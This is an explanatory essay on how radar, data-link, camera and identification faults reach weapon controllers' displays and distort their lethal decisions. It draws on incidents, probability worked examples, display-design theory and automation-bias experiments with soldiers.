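# Sensor faults, missing data and lethal decisions made from a screen

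## What a weapon's controller sees, and through what

Many modern weapons hit targets that the people firing them cannot see directly. A warship's missile can hit an aircraft many kilometres away, and the crew of an armed drone may be on a different continent from the drone. The controller of such a weapon is the person who authorises, supervises or can stop its attack, such as an operator, a watch officer or a commander. Controllers usually know the target only as a symbol, text or video on a display.

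Much equipment and software sits between the target and the controller's display, and any part of it can fail. Some faults blank the screen or raise an alarm. Others are silent failures, which leave the picture wrong or incomplete but looking normal. Mistakes about what a display showed, or failed to show, have killed people. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a fighter and shot it down. In 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy jet, whose crew survived. Following one detection from the outside world to the trigger shows where errors can enter.

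### From the echo to the symbol

Air defence is the clearest example because its equipment goes through every step. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) describe four parts that these systems share: radars that find and follow objects, a command module that processes the radar data and plots possible interception points, launchers, and missiles or shells.

The radar transmits pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. The delay gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna gives its bearing, and on many radars the shift in the echo's frequency gives how fast the object is approaching or receding. An ordinary air-search radar produces no photograph, so its data don't include the shape of the aircraft or the airline's name on its side, which an observer at a window would notice first.

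The receiver also picks up echoes from waves, rain, birds and hillsides, along with its own electrical noise. A signal processor removes most of this by keeping only echoes stronger than a threshold and, commonly, filtering out things that move too slowly to be aircraft. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but also discards the faint echoes of small or distant objects. The processor outputs a short list of detections, each with a position and a time, and discards the rest of the signal.

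One detection does not show where an object is heading. Tracking software therefore joins successive detections into a track, the record a combat system keeps of one detected object. For each track the software predicts where the object should be at the radar's next look, searches near that point for a new detection, and corrects the prediction part of the way towards it. In its simplest form:

new position = predicted position + k × (measured position − predicted position)

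with k between 0 and 1. Suppose the software predicts an aircraft at a range of 40.0 km, the radar measures 40.6 km, and k is 0.5. The track moves to 40.3 km, where neither the prediction nor the radar had put the aircraft. A small k gives a smooth track that follows a sudden turn late; a large k gives a prompt track that jitters. If no detection turns up, many trackers carry on with the prediction alone for a while, and the symbol keeps moving across the screen. The tracker discards the scatter of the individual measurements, which is a pity, since the scatter is some indication of how good the track is.

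Bode and Watts point out that air-defence systems form nodes in larger networks and can take targeting data from other radars. They receive it over a data link, a radio network that ships, aircraft and ground units use to share tracks, positions and orders. NATO's main data link is Link 16. Its track messages carry a number, position, course, speed and identity in a fixed format, but not the radar echoes behind them. The receiving ship's software must determine whether a track from the link and a track from the ship's own radar belong to the same aircraft, mainly by comparing position, course, speed and height. If they match, it shows a single track, generally from the source with the better data. Any remaining disagreement between the sources might have made someone suspicious, but the screen usually doesn't show it.

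Next the track needs an identity. One piece of evidence is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A valid answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence does not prove hostility, because the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, and airliners do not carry the secret military codes at all. The other evidence is the object's behaviour. In Bode and Watts' account, the system compares its trajectory and speed with approved engagement zones, which are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the crew consult their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may fire. The result is a label such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile". The label does not include the reasons for it, so a track that three independent sources identify as hostile can carry the same label as one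 that somebody labelled in a hurry.

The display shows the track as a symbol. Its colour and outline indicate identity (on NATO displays blue means friend and red means hostile), and a short line shows course and speed. Height, IFF replies and the track's history are often in a text window that the controller has to open. This simplification is necessary because nobody could fight a ship from raw echoes. But unless the designers chose to show the difference, a symbol based on one old detection looks the same as one based on fifty fresh ones.

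A video camera records visible light, while an infrared camera records differences in heat, so it works at night but does not show colour or most writing. The controller sees more or less what the camera recorded, and a person does much of the recognising that software does in air defence. However, a zoomed-in camera leaves out everything beside the target, compression for the radio link removes fine detail, and the link adds delay. Drone crews still care more about the picture than the aircraft. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, cites research on reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about where it pointed, so designers turned to interfaces that relieved them of steering the aircraft.

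### What the controller makes of it

Researchers who study people at control panels use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The standard account, which Puscas takes from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. Perception is taking in the basic data, which for a tactical commander are the location, type and capabilities of enemy and friendly forces in an area. Comprehension is understanding what those data mean for the commander's objectives, for instance that several enemy aircraft have appeared where they threaten the plan. Projection is predicting what will happen in the near future, such as where and how those aircraft will attack.

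The levels build on each other, so an error caused by a sensor fault carries from one to the next. A controller with a wrong height or a missing track can reason soundly through comprehension and projection and still be confidently wrong. Stress, workload and poor teamwork also damage situation awareness, as Puscas notes, but better training will not restore a track that the software dropped. Somebody on a ship's bridge can sometimes look out of the window, but the controller of a distant uncrewed system has no sensory connection to the machine except the interface. Any check has to come through another channel, such as a voice radio or a second sensor.

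A display also has to represent the weapon itself. Puscas lists observability (the controller can monitor the system's status), predictability (the controller understands how it behaves) and directability (the controller can influence it). A controller who does not know that the weapon is in automatic mode has little use for even a perfect picture of the target.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

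How much the screen has to show depends on the controller's role. With a controller "in the loop", the weapon fires only if that person approves, while with a controller "on the loop", it fires unless that person stops it. A person may also act earlier, by setting the kinds of target, the area and the time within which a weapon may attack before activating it.

Sources draw these lines in different places. Bode and Watts use a five-level scale of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person deliberates about a specific target. At the second, a person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, a person approves a target that the program has selected. At the fourth, a person has only a limited time to veto the target, and at the fifth, no person is involved. Bode and Watts classify the third level as "on the loop", although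 the weapon cannot fire without approval, because approval can in practice become a time-limited veto when an air-defence system runs at machine speed. That seems right as a description of some crews' work, but the formal difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto still matters when data go missing.

A controller who approves each shot needs a screen that shows enough about the target to distinguish it from anything it might be confused with. The screen has to show what the target has been identified as and on what basis, how old the data are, and what else is nearby. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, counts "fire and forget" missiles among human-in-the-loop weapons because a person selects the target before launch. With such a missile, the controller may have no way to use better information that arrives ten seconds after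 launch.

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross says that a controller supervising a weapon with a veto needs situation awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control. The display therefore has to show which target the weapon has selected before it fires, how many seconds remain, and whether a stop command would get through. If the controller sees nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, but a weapon that fires unless vetoed shoots. Holding fire is not always safe, since a ship that fails to shoot at a real missile may lose its crew. The veto also depends on the controller's readiness to contradict the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output or the absence of an alert over other available evidence, can weaken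 that readiness.

A controller who sets a weapon's limits beforehand needs the most information and often gets the least from a screen. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it, so its user will not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The user can know the area. The display would have to show who and what is inside it, how old that information is, and what is likely to enter before the weapon stops operating. Once the weapon is on its way, the user may have nothing more to look at. US policy allows this arrangement. It requires "human judgment over the use of force", which covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that this does not mean a human in the loop.

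### Which weapons the evidence is about

Most documented cases of error involve air-defence systems with automated functions or remotely piloted aircraft. Few involve weapons that choose their targets alone, partly because such weapons have been a minority and have worked in narrow roles. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the ICRC, found 154 systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Forty-nine met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets but left the decision to a person. Almost all the autonomous weapons had a human supervisor in real time, and they generally defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles.

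Those figures are old, and practice has changed since. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, US targeting doctrine from April 2026 describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", although the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Secrecy also limits what is known. Public information does not always establish how far people took part in an individual attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), so a short list of known cases is poor evidence that few have happened.

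Still, the older cases bear on autonomous weapons, mainly because the machinery is the same. An air-defence system in automatic mode detects, tracks, prioritises and fires within limits that people set in advance. Switching to manual mode changes who releases the weapon, but not how the track was produced. Puscas notes that operators can't always see the difference between an automated and an autonomous system, and that the problems may be very similar. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, listed malfunctions, degraded communications and breakdowns between human and machine as sources of unintended attacks by both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should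 count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or munition that delivers the force.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has seen less of a parallel. In a 2020 paper that Bode and Watts discuss, it argued that systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun on warships operate within tight limits in fairly controlled settings, fire at munitions and not at people, and let a human override them, so they seem to remain under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts respond by citing the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war. These cases show that air defences do kill people, even with a human controller present. However, none of the five involved Iron Dome or Phalanx, and because they were selected as failures, they cannot be used to estimate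 how often such systems work correctly.

The comparison weakens further where the technology differs. The autonomous weapons in the ICRC's account mostly used simple, rule-based software to recognise the signatures of objects such as missiles or radars. A weapon that uses machine learning to pick out vehicles or people may fail in ways that no air-defence investigation has recorded, and in places with many more civilians. Drone strikes provide a great deal of evidence about what a person can and cannot make out in a video, but little about how well people supervise a weapon that chooses its own targets, because in most of them a person chose the target.

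In nearly all the documented cases, the faulty data reached a person through a display before the weapon fired, or at least while someone could still stop it. In a weapon that selects its own target, data can go directly from the sensor to the trigger. This removes the risk that a controller will misread the data, but also the chance that a controller will doubt it.

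## How a sensor fault becomes a wrong picture

Many sensor faults give a controller no reason to doubt the picture. Engineers tend to sort faults by cause, such as a broken part, a software error or an enemy's interference. Sorting them by what appears on the screen is more useful here, because causes and displays don't match one to one.

### Six faults, as the controller sees them

| Fault | What appears on the screen | Silent failure? |
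|---|---|---|
| Blank feed | A black window, or an area with no symbols | No if the whole display goes dark; yes if one of several sensors drops out |
| Stale data | An old position, height or video frame, shown as current | Yes, unless the display shows the age of the data |
| Misaligned sensor | Steady, clean tracks in the wrong place | Yes |
| Merged or split track | One symbol for two objects, or two symbols for one | Usually, though a split can look odd |
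| Wrong label | A correct position with the wrong identity | Yes |
| Jammed or falsified signal | Clutter or missing tracks from jamming; plausible false data from falsification | Jamming is often obvious; falsification is silent by design |

A completely blank feed does the least harm, because the controller knows that the data have stopped. It is worse when one radar of several fails, because the screen then shows no symbols in the area that only that radar covered, just as it would if no aircraft were there. Alastair Faulkner, writing for the SCSC (Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club), warns that missing data may go undetected and cause harm through the people who trust the system. The SCSC's guidance on data safety gives the civilian example of an Excel file that silently cut off imported Covid-19 test results after 65,536 records.

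With stale data, the error can grow as fast as the object moves. If an airliner is flying at 250 metres per second, a position twelve seconds old is 3 km out. When video freezes, a frame of an empty road looks just like live video of an empty road, and a person who walks into view after the freeze does not appear.

A misaligned radar measures distance correctly but direction wrongly, because its record of which way it points is off. The sideways error is roughly the range multiplied by the misalignment angle in radians. A misalignment of one degree, or about 0.0175 radians, therefore displaces an aircraft 40 km away by about 700 metres on the screen. Since the angle is off by the same amount in every measurement, the track doesn't jitter, and a controller who judges the data by the track's smoothness will think the data are good. Misalignment played a part when Iran shot down an airliner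 in 2020.

Merged and split tracks come from the tracking software. If two aircraft fly closer together than the radar can separate, the tracker receives one detection and the display shows one symbol. When two aircraft cross, the tracker may attach each new detection to the wrong track, which swaps their labels. If two misaligned radars place the same aircraft 700 metres apart, the software may split the track and show two aircraft. One symbol may then be labelled friendly while the other has no identity.

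A wrong label can come from recognition software, from an IFF reply that the system attached to a neighbouring track, or from a person who pressed the wrong key. Once a ship sends the label over the data link, other ships may display it too. The matching labels can then look like agreement between several sources, although they all come from the same mistake.

Jamming hides a radar's echoes in noise. Crude jamming fills the screen with clutter, which any trained operator notices. But many radars automatically raise their detection threshold as noise rises, which clears the clutter and can also remove real aircraft from the screen. Falsification, often called spoofing, gives the sensor a false signal that looks genuine. In a hypothetical example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an autonomous scout takes location data from a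 nearby phone mast, an enemy supplies false data, and the scout marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

### UNIDIR's "known unknowns"

Engineers can anticipate all six of these faults, but researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argue that autonomous weapons will also fail in unforeseeable ways. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) explains that such a system needs data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data its developers built and tested it for. War makes it hard to meet any of these requirements. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and differences between development and deployment data.

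Most of that list overlaps with the faults in the table, but a mismatch with the development data can occur even when every sensor is working. *Popular Science* gives the example of an infrared sensor that picks up the heat of several radiators close together, which the system mistakes for people. The radiators are warm, so a technician would find nothing to repair. The scene is unlike those used to train the software, so the controller sees a wrong label. A real demonstration in October 2020 went wrong in a similar way. An executive of a military sensor company was presenting a targeting algorithm that he claimed could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. *Popular Science* reports that the video marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

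The argument that such failures are certain starts from the limited sample of conditions on which developers build and test a system. The battlefield always varies more than that sample, partly because an enemy tries to make it vary. A system used for long enough will therefore meet data outside the sample, and its developers have no test result for what it does then. They can be sure that some failure is coming but can't say which. Holland Michel calls this a "known unknown".

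It is fair to call a dangerous failure "inevitable" for a weapon that an army uses thousands of times, but the word is too strong for one attack. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a weapon meets an untested condition once in 500 uses and fails dangerously in a tenth of those cases. Its dangerous failure rate is 1 in 5,000, so a single use is very likely to go well. Over 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one dangerous failure is 1 − (4,999/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%.

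Testing can lower the failure rate, but it is a poor way to prove that a rare failure is absent. A weapon that fails once in a hundred uses still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Even that calculation assumes that failures are random and independent, and that the trials resemble war. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), writing about self-driving vehicles, object to the assumption because some failures are neither random nor independent. They argue that a system that has passed its tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. For example, a hundred more trials in the desert would reveal very little about failures caused by fog.

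The best numerical evidence for unforeseen failures comes from cars, because armies rarely publish how their systems perform. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) analyses self-driving car crashes in California in 2023. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections accounted for 10% and planning mistakes for 7%. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, so 83% of the crashes fell into categories that emerged once the cars were on real roads.

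The 50% figure may overstate false detections. Cummings infers them largely from rear-end collisions, but about 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the 50% may be due to ordinary tailgating. The cars also relied on neural networks, whereas Cummings notes that most AI in current weapons follows written rules. Still, the cars were heavily tested and drove on mapped streets, where nobody was shooting at them or trying to deceive them.

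In one of the crashes she describes, missing data led a machine to act wrongly. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The Cruise car detected the pedestrian, braked and hit her, and its accelerometers registered the collision. The pedestrian fell underneath, where the car had no sensors. No longer detecting her, the car moved towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. The software treated missing data as if no one were there, the same mistake a controller makes when he takes a dead sector of a radar display for empty sky.

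Defence researchers have proposed several remedies. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* acknowledges that training data rarely represent operations, where data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately hostile, and calls for regular software updates. The US Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testing autonomous systems during development, includes continuous testing, adversarial testing and "runtime assurance". Runtime assurance usually means that a separate monitor watches the running system and forces it into a safe state when it leaves set limits. This helps with part of the problem, because the monitor can stop a weapon that strays outside its permitted area, whatever the cause. But if the software mistakes a warm radiator inside that area for a person, the monitor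 won't step in, because the weapon hasn't crossed any limit it checks.

Another remedy is redundancy, such as a second sensor or a backup computer. Spazian and colleagues warn that redundancy can make a system more complex or encourage automation bias in the person overseeing it. They also point to hidden interactions between parts that each work as designed, which is one way a backup can create a new failure.

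Holland Michel gave *Popular Science* the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports few civilians in an area. The soldiers who act on the report wouldn't necessarily know that it was faulty, and might not have time to check. The same problem applies to every controller. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), he also described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and said that this made the systems unique among complex weapons, which is doubtful. Ordinary radars and data links have also failed in ways that surprised their builders, and a weapon that recognises only incoming missiles at sea meets far less variety than one that targets people in a city.

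### Whether the screen holds enough information

Designers can't plan a display around faults that nobody has imagined, but for familiar faults they can at least calculate which missing readings would leave the controller unable to do the job. *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) provides a test of whether a person could, in principle, work out the quantities a task depends on from the readings on the screen.

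The system's state, x, is a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and a known matrix, A, describes how the state changes when nobody is steering. Each reading on the display has a row of numbers, s, and its value is s multiplied by x. A person who watches a reading over time also sees how fast it is changing, and how fast that rate is changing. These rates correspond to the further rows sA, sA² and so on, up to the point where the control inputs start to affect the result.

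Stack all these rows, for every reading on the display, into one matrix T. The rank of T is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others, and so counts how many independent quantities the person can work out. The display supports the task if:

rank of T for the display = rank of T for the display plus the task's own readings

In words, showing the task's quantities directly would add nothing that the person couldn't already work out.

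Their example is a robot that moves along a line, carries a camera that can turn, and must stay above a minimum speed. Its state consists of its position, velocity, acceleration and camera heading. A display of position alone has rank 3, because watching position also reveals velocity and acceleration. Adding velocity leaves the rank at 3, so the display passes. A display of acceleration alone has rank 1, and adding velocity raises it to 2. This display fails because a person can add up changes in speed but doesn't know the starting speed. A display of the camera's heading alone also fails, because heading is unrelated to speed. Of the 15 possible displays, 12 pass. The three that fail show only acceleration, only heading, or only those two together.

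Vinod and colleagues also applied the test to a model power grid with 54 generators, in which the operator had to maintain the flow of power to one point. In normal operation, each generator's reading showed only that generator's condition, so the operator needed every reading that the task involved and could not have inferred a lost one from the others. When every second generator was out of action, the readings were more closely linked, and a display could omit two of the generators that defined the task and still be sufficient. The losses an operator can tolerate therefore depend on how the system behaves as well as on how many readings are on the screen.

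The same test works for an aircraft. Hammond, in *Observability of user-interfaces*, a master's thesis, applied related conditions to a model of how a flight-management system controls an aircraft's vertical motion. The following case is simpler and invented. A controller wants to know whether an unidentified aircraft is climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, or coming down towards the ship. The state is height and climb rate, and with a steady climb rate:

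A = [0 1; 0 0]

height reading = [1 0]

climb rate = [0 1]

Multiplying the height row by A gives [0 1], which is the climb rate. The display has rank 2, and adding the climb rate leaves the rank at 2, so the display passes the test. The controller can tell a climb from a descent just by watching the height change.

Now the height feed freezes at 3,000 metres while the aircraft climbs at 10 metres per second. Ninety seconds later the aircraft is at 3,900 metres, but the screen still shows 3,000, and the controller works out a climb rate of zero. The frozen number no longer depends on the aircraft's present state, so its row is now [0 0] and the rank is 0. Adding a row for the climb rate would raise the rank to 1, so the display can't determine the climb rate. An aircraft flying level at 3,000 metres and one climbing through 3,900 produce the same reading, and even a skilled and careful controller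 can't tell them apart from that number. The aircraft's position may keep updating, so the symbol moves across the map and the track looks normal.

The designer's calculation still passes the display because it used the matrix rows for a working one. Vinod and colleagues assume known equations and automation that works correctly, and their test doesn't represent a sensor that sticks or drifts. They also don't consider how the display presents the information, and assume that the person can make sense of it. A height that is hard to find in a text window counts as much in the matrix as one in large figures beside the symbol.

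Their method of choosing a display selects the smallest set of readings that passes, to avoid overloading the person, and requires more information only when the person's trust in the automation is low. A second, independent height reading adds nothing to the rank, so a designer who follows the method strictly would leave it out, even though that reading would expose the frozen one. Showing the age of each reading also helps, and some displays do report the health of their sensors. A label reading "90 seconds old" lets the controller know that the climb rate is missing, although it doesn't restore it.

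### How much a silent transponder proves

Crews sometimes treat missing data as evidence, as when they take silence after an IFF challenge as a sign of an enemy. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the ship's equipment would have received a reply if there had been one. IFF failures figured in the USS Gettysburg shootdown, but the numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

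Suppose one in ten unknown tracks is hostile, the rest are friends, and hostile aircraft never reply to IFF challenges. When the ship's IFF equipment works, friends still fail to reply 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 unknown tracks, 100 are hostile and silent, and 18 of the 900 friends are silent too. A silent track therefore has a 100 in 118 chance of being hostile, or about 85%.

If the ship's equipment is certainly dead, every track is silent. Silence then proves nothing, and the chance is still the original 10%.

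The hard case is a controller who isn't sure. Say that, before sending the challenge, there is a 30% chance that the equipment is dead. A friend is then silent with probability 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.314, and:

chance that a silent track is hostile = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.314) = 26%

Dead equipment always produces silence, while working equipment produces it for only about 12% of tracks. One silent challenge therefore raises the chance that the equipment is dead from 30% to 78%, so the 10% figure should get most of the weight when it is averaged with the 85% figure. Many people would expect a result nearer 62% because they would still weight 85% and 10% in proportions of 70 to 30, ignoring the evidence from the silence.

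If the controller challenges two unrelated unknown tracks and neither replies, the chance that the equipment is dead rises to 97%, and the chance that a given track is hostile falls to 12%. A controller who treats the two silences as separate warnings will become more alarmed just when dead equipment has become the more likely explanation. That controller is assuming that failures are independent, an assumption Koopman and colleagues object to in vehicle testing. A single reply from any aircraft shows that the equipment works, and the chance that a track that stays silent is hostile returns to 85%. Challenging an aircraft that the crew already know to be friendly is therefore an easy and valuable check.

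### When to fire

A probability doesn't settle whether to shoot. Call the chance that the target is hostile p, the loss from shooting a friend L_wrong, and the loss from failing to shoot an attacker L_missed. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_missed. Firing has the lower expected loss when:

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_missed)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss from a missed attacker is four times the loss from a wrongful shot, perhaps because the ship has a large crew and the aircraft a small one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

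| Chance that the IFF equipment is dead | Chance that a silent track is hostile | Equal losses (threshold 50%) | Miss four times as costly (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | Fire | Fire |
| 5% | 62% | Fire | Fire |
| 30% | 26% | Hold | Fire |
| 100% | 10% | Hold | Hold |

When there is a 26% chance that a contact is an attacker, two controllers with the same screen and the same beliefs about their equipment should act differently if they weigh the losses differently. The one who fires will be shooting at a friend about three times in four. The rule permits this because it treats one missed attacker as equal to four wrongful shots, so anyone who finds the result intolerable is disputing that ratio.

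A small chance that the equipment is dead can change the decision from firing to holding. If a wrongful shot and failing to fire on a hostile aircraft are equally bad, holding becomes the better choice once that chance passes about 9%. If failing to fire is four times as bad, the change comes at about 43%. If the wrongful shot is four times as bad, as it might be with a full airliner and a well-defended ship, firing requires an 80% probability that the aircraft is hostile, and a 1% chance that the equipment is dead is enough to make holding the better choice.

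The calculation allows only two choices, firing and holding, while a real controller can often wait, call the aircraft by radio or turn another sensor on it. Waiting is also risky, since a missile may be seconds away. The calculation uses IFF as the only evidence, although speed, height and route would all change the probability, and those readings can be faulty too. It divides aircraft into friends and enemies, which leaves out airliners. It also assumes that the equipment is either working or dead, when it may work in one direction and fail in another.

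Nobody on a ship's bridge can look up what share of unknown tracks are hostile on a given night, yet the probability that a silent track is hostile depends heavily on that share. If one track in a hundred is hostile rather than one in ten, silence means only a 34% chance of an enemy, even when the equipment is perfect. The losses are no easier to establish, and legal duties towards civilians constrain the decision whatever ratio between those losses a commander prefers.

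The 30% is the most awkward number, because the controller must think of the fault before giving it a probability. A controller who doesn't know that the IFF equipment can fail silently has in effect entered zero, so the calculation gives 85%.

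## What experiments show about people deciding from faulty data

The IFF calculation describes what a perfectly rational controller would conclude from doubtful equipment, while experiments test what people do. An experimenter knows which targets are hostile, can give many people the same faulty information, and can count their mistakes. But no lives depend on the participants' answers, and many of them are students.

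### Two kinds of automation bias

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false cue from the machine. For example, a controller fires on an airliner because the display labels it "hostile", although the height reading shows it climbing away. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a drone operator whose software draws boxes around people may overlook an unmarked child in plain view beside a wall.

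Either error counts as bias only if the person had other evidence and gave it too little weight. A controller who follows a frozen height reading because nothing else on board measures height has made a mistake but has not shown bias. Many accounts of people "trusting the machine" leave out this distinction, which matters because training can correct only the bias.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes compliance, which is how a person responds when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how a person behaves while the system is silent. The two are partly independent, so a crew may take every alarm seriously and still keep a careful lookout between alarms. False alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed targets mainly reduce reliance, although in some experiments false alarms reduced both.

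### Soldiers with an unreliable identification aid

The most realistic of these experiments used live ammunition. Kogler put twelve US military police soldiers on a rifle range in Maryland (*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, 2003). Silhouettes popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Friends wore the army's standard camouflage pattern and enemies wore tiger stripes. Each run presented five friends and ten enemies, and the soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and fire at as few friends as possible.

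A switch on the rifle simulated an aid that the US Army was then developing, in which a laser on the rifle queries a radio transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A soldier who pressed the switch heard either "friend" or "unknown" in a headset. Each soldier shot without the aid, with a perfect aid, and with an aid that recognised three of the five friends and returned "unknown" for the other two. Kogler calls this last aid 60% reliable. Enemies always produced "unknown", so the aid never identified an enemy as a friend. Flat batteries, broken antennas and allies without transponders would all cause friends to be reported as "unknown".

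The soldiers also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The darkest pair made it nearly as dark as dusk. Every soldier completed all nine combinations of goggles and aid, which came to 108 runs and 1,620 targets.

With the perfect aid, the soldiers fired at none of the 180 friends who appeared. With no aid and the darkest goggles, they fired at an average of 3.4 out of five friends, or 68%. Soldiers with the faulty aid fired at significantly more friends than soldiers with the perfect one when they wore either of the two darker pairs of goggles, but not when they wore the clear pair.

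Kogler's results don't show that a less reliable aid increases friendly fire compared with no aid, although he warns that it may if soldiers misuse it. In the clear and medium goggles, the faulty aid and no aid gave statistically similar results, but with only twelve soldiers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the darkest goggles, the faulty aid was significantly better than no aid, because even a soldier who obeyed it blindly and shot at every "unknown" would fire at two friends in five, compared with the 3.4 in five that soldiers fired at without an aid.

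The aid didn't seem to slow the soldiers or make them miss more enemies. They failed to engage about one enemy in ten, whichever aid and goggles they had. Their first shot at an enemy took 3.3 seconds on average with an aid and 3.4 without, even though the query alone took 1.9 seconds. Kogler concludes that the reply let them decide faster, which made up for the time spent asking.

An earlier laboratory study, which Kogler summarises, gives more reason to worry about automation bias. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) showed college students pictures of military terrain on a computer screen, some of which contained a camouflaged soldier, and gave them a detection aid that was 60%, 75% or 100% reliable. The students over-relied on the aid more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was very unreliable, and they adjusted little to how reliable it was. The students had no weapon and could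 not shoot anyone by mistake, which is partly why Kogler ran a study on a firing range.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler's soldiers knew before each run whether their aid was perfect or 60% reliable. A Canadian programme tested whether such a warning makes a difference. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the programme's experiments, which Wang, Jamieson, Neyedli and Hollands ran with simulated rifle-mounted aids.

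In the first experiment, participants who didn't know the aid's reliability had difficulty estimating it. They trusted an aid more if they believed it was reliable, and used it more if they trusted it, but the link between belief and use was weak. Someone who misjudged an aid's reliability could therefore rely on it too much or too little. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, they trusted and used the aid appropriately. Bryant's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how many wrongful shots this information prevented.

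"Appropriate" has a technical meaning here. The researchers calculated how ready a person ought to be to shoot, given the proportion of enemies and the penalties for each mistake, and compared this with how ready the participants actually were. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions based on ambiguous evidence, puts the firing threshold from the IFF calculation in another form. A person should shoot when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where:

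β = (chance of a friend / chance of an enemy) × (cost of a wrongful shot / cost of a missed enemy)

In Kogler's experiment, each run with the faulty aid produced twelve "unknown" replies, ten from enemies and two from friends. If the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 2/10, or 0.2. After hearing "unknown", a soldier should then hold fire only if, judging by sight alone, the target is more than five times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. A soldier who could hardly see through dark goggles would seldom have evidence that strong. Some of the shots at friends with the faulty aid may have been sensible decisions that turned out badly, so it would be unfair to the soldiers to count them all as automation bias.

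The same aid would be far more dangerous where friends outnumber enemies. Among ten friends and one enemy, it would return "unknown" for four friends and the enemy. β is then 4, so the soldier should hold fire unless the target looks at least four times as likely to be an enemy. A label reading "60% reliable" would be the same in both places. It is useful to tell people how often an aid works, but they also need to know roughly how many friends and enemies are present.

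Greg Jamieson, who led the University of Toronto's part of the work, said in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that a targeting aid doesn't have to be perfect. He said designers could instead focus on explaining its reliability, provided that a human still pulls the trigger and understands the technology's pitfalls. The experiment supports him when the reliability is known and constant. It offers weaker support if a weapon's transponder query is 99% reliable in the morning but stops working after a cable comes loose, because the label would still show 99%.

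### When the picture itself is poor

A controller who doubts a label can sometimes check it against what the target looks like, but as the picture deteriorates, this check gets weaker and people depend more on the label. After each run, Kogler asked the soldiers how much they had relied on their eyes and how much on the aid. They said they relied more on their eyes in clear goggles and more on the aid in the darkest goggles. But their answers did not differ significantly between the perfect aid and the faulty one, even though they knew which they had. They seem to have turned to the aid because they couldn't see, without much considering how good it was.

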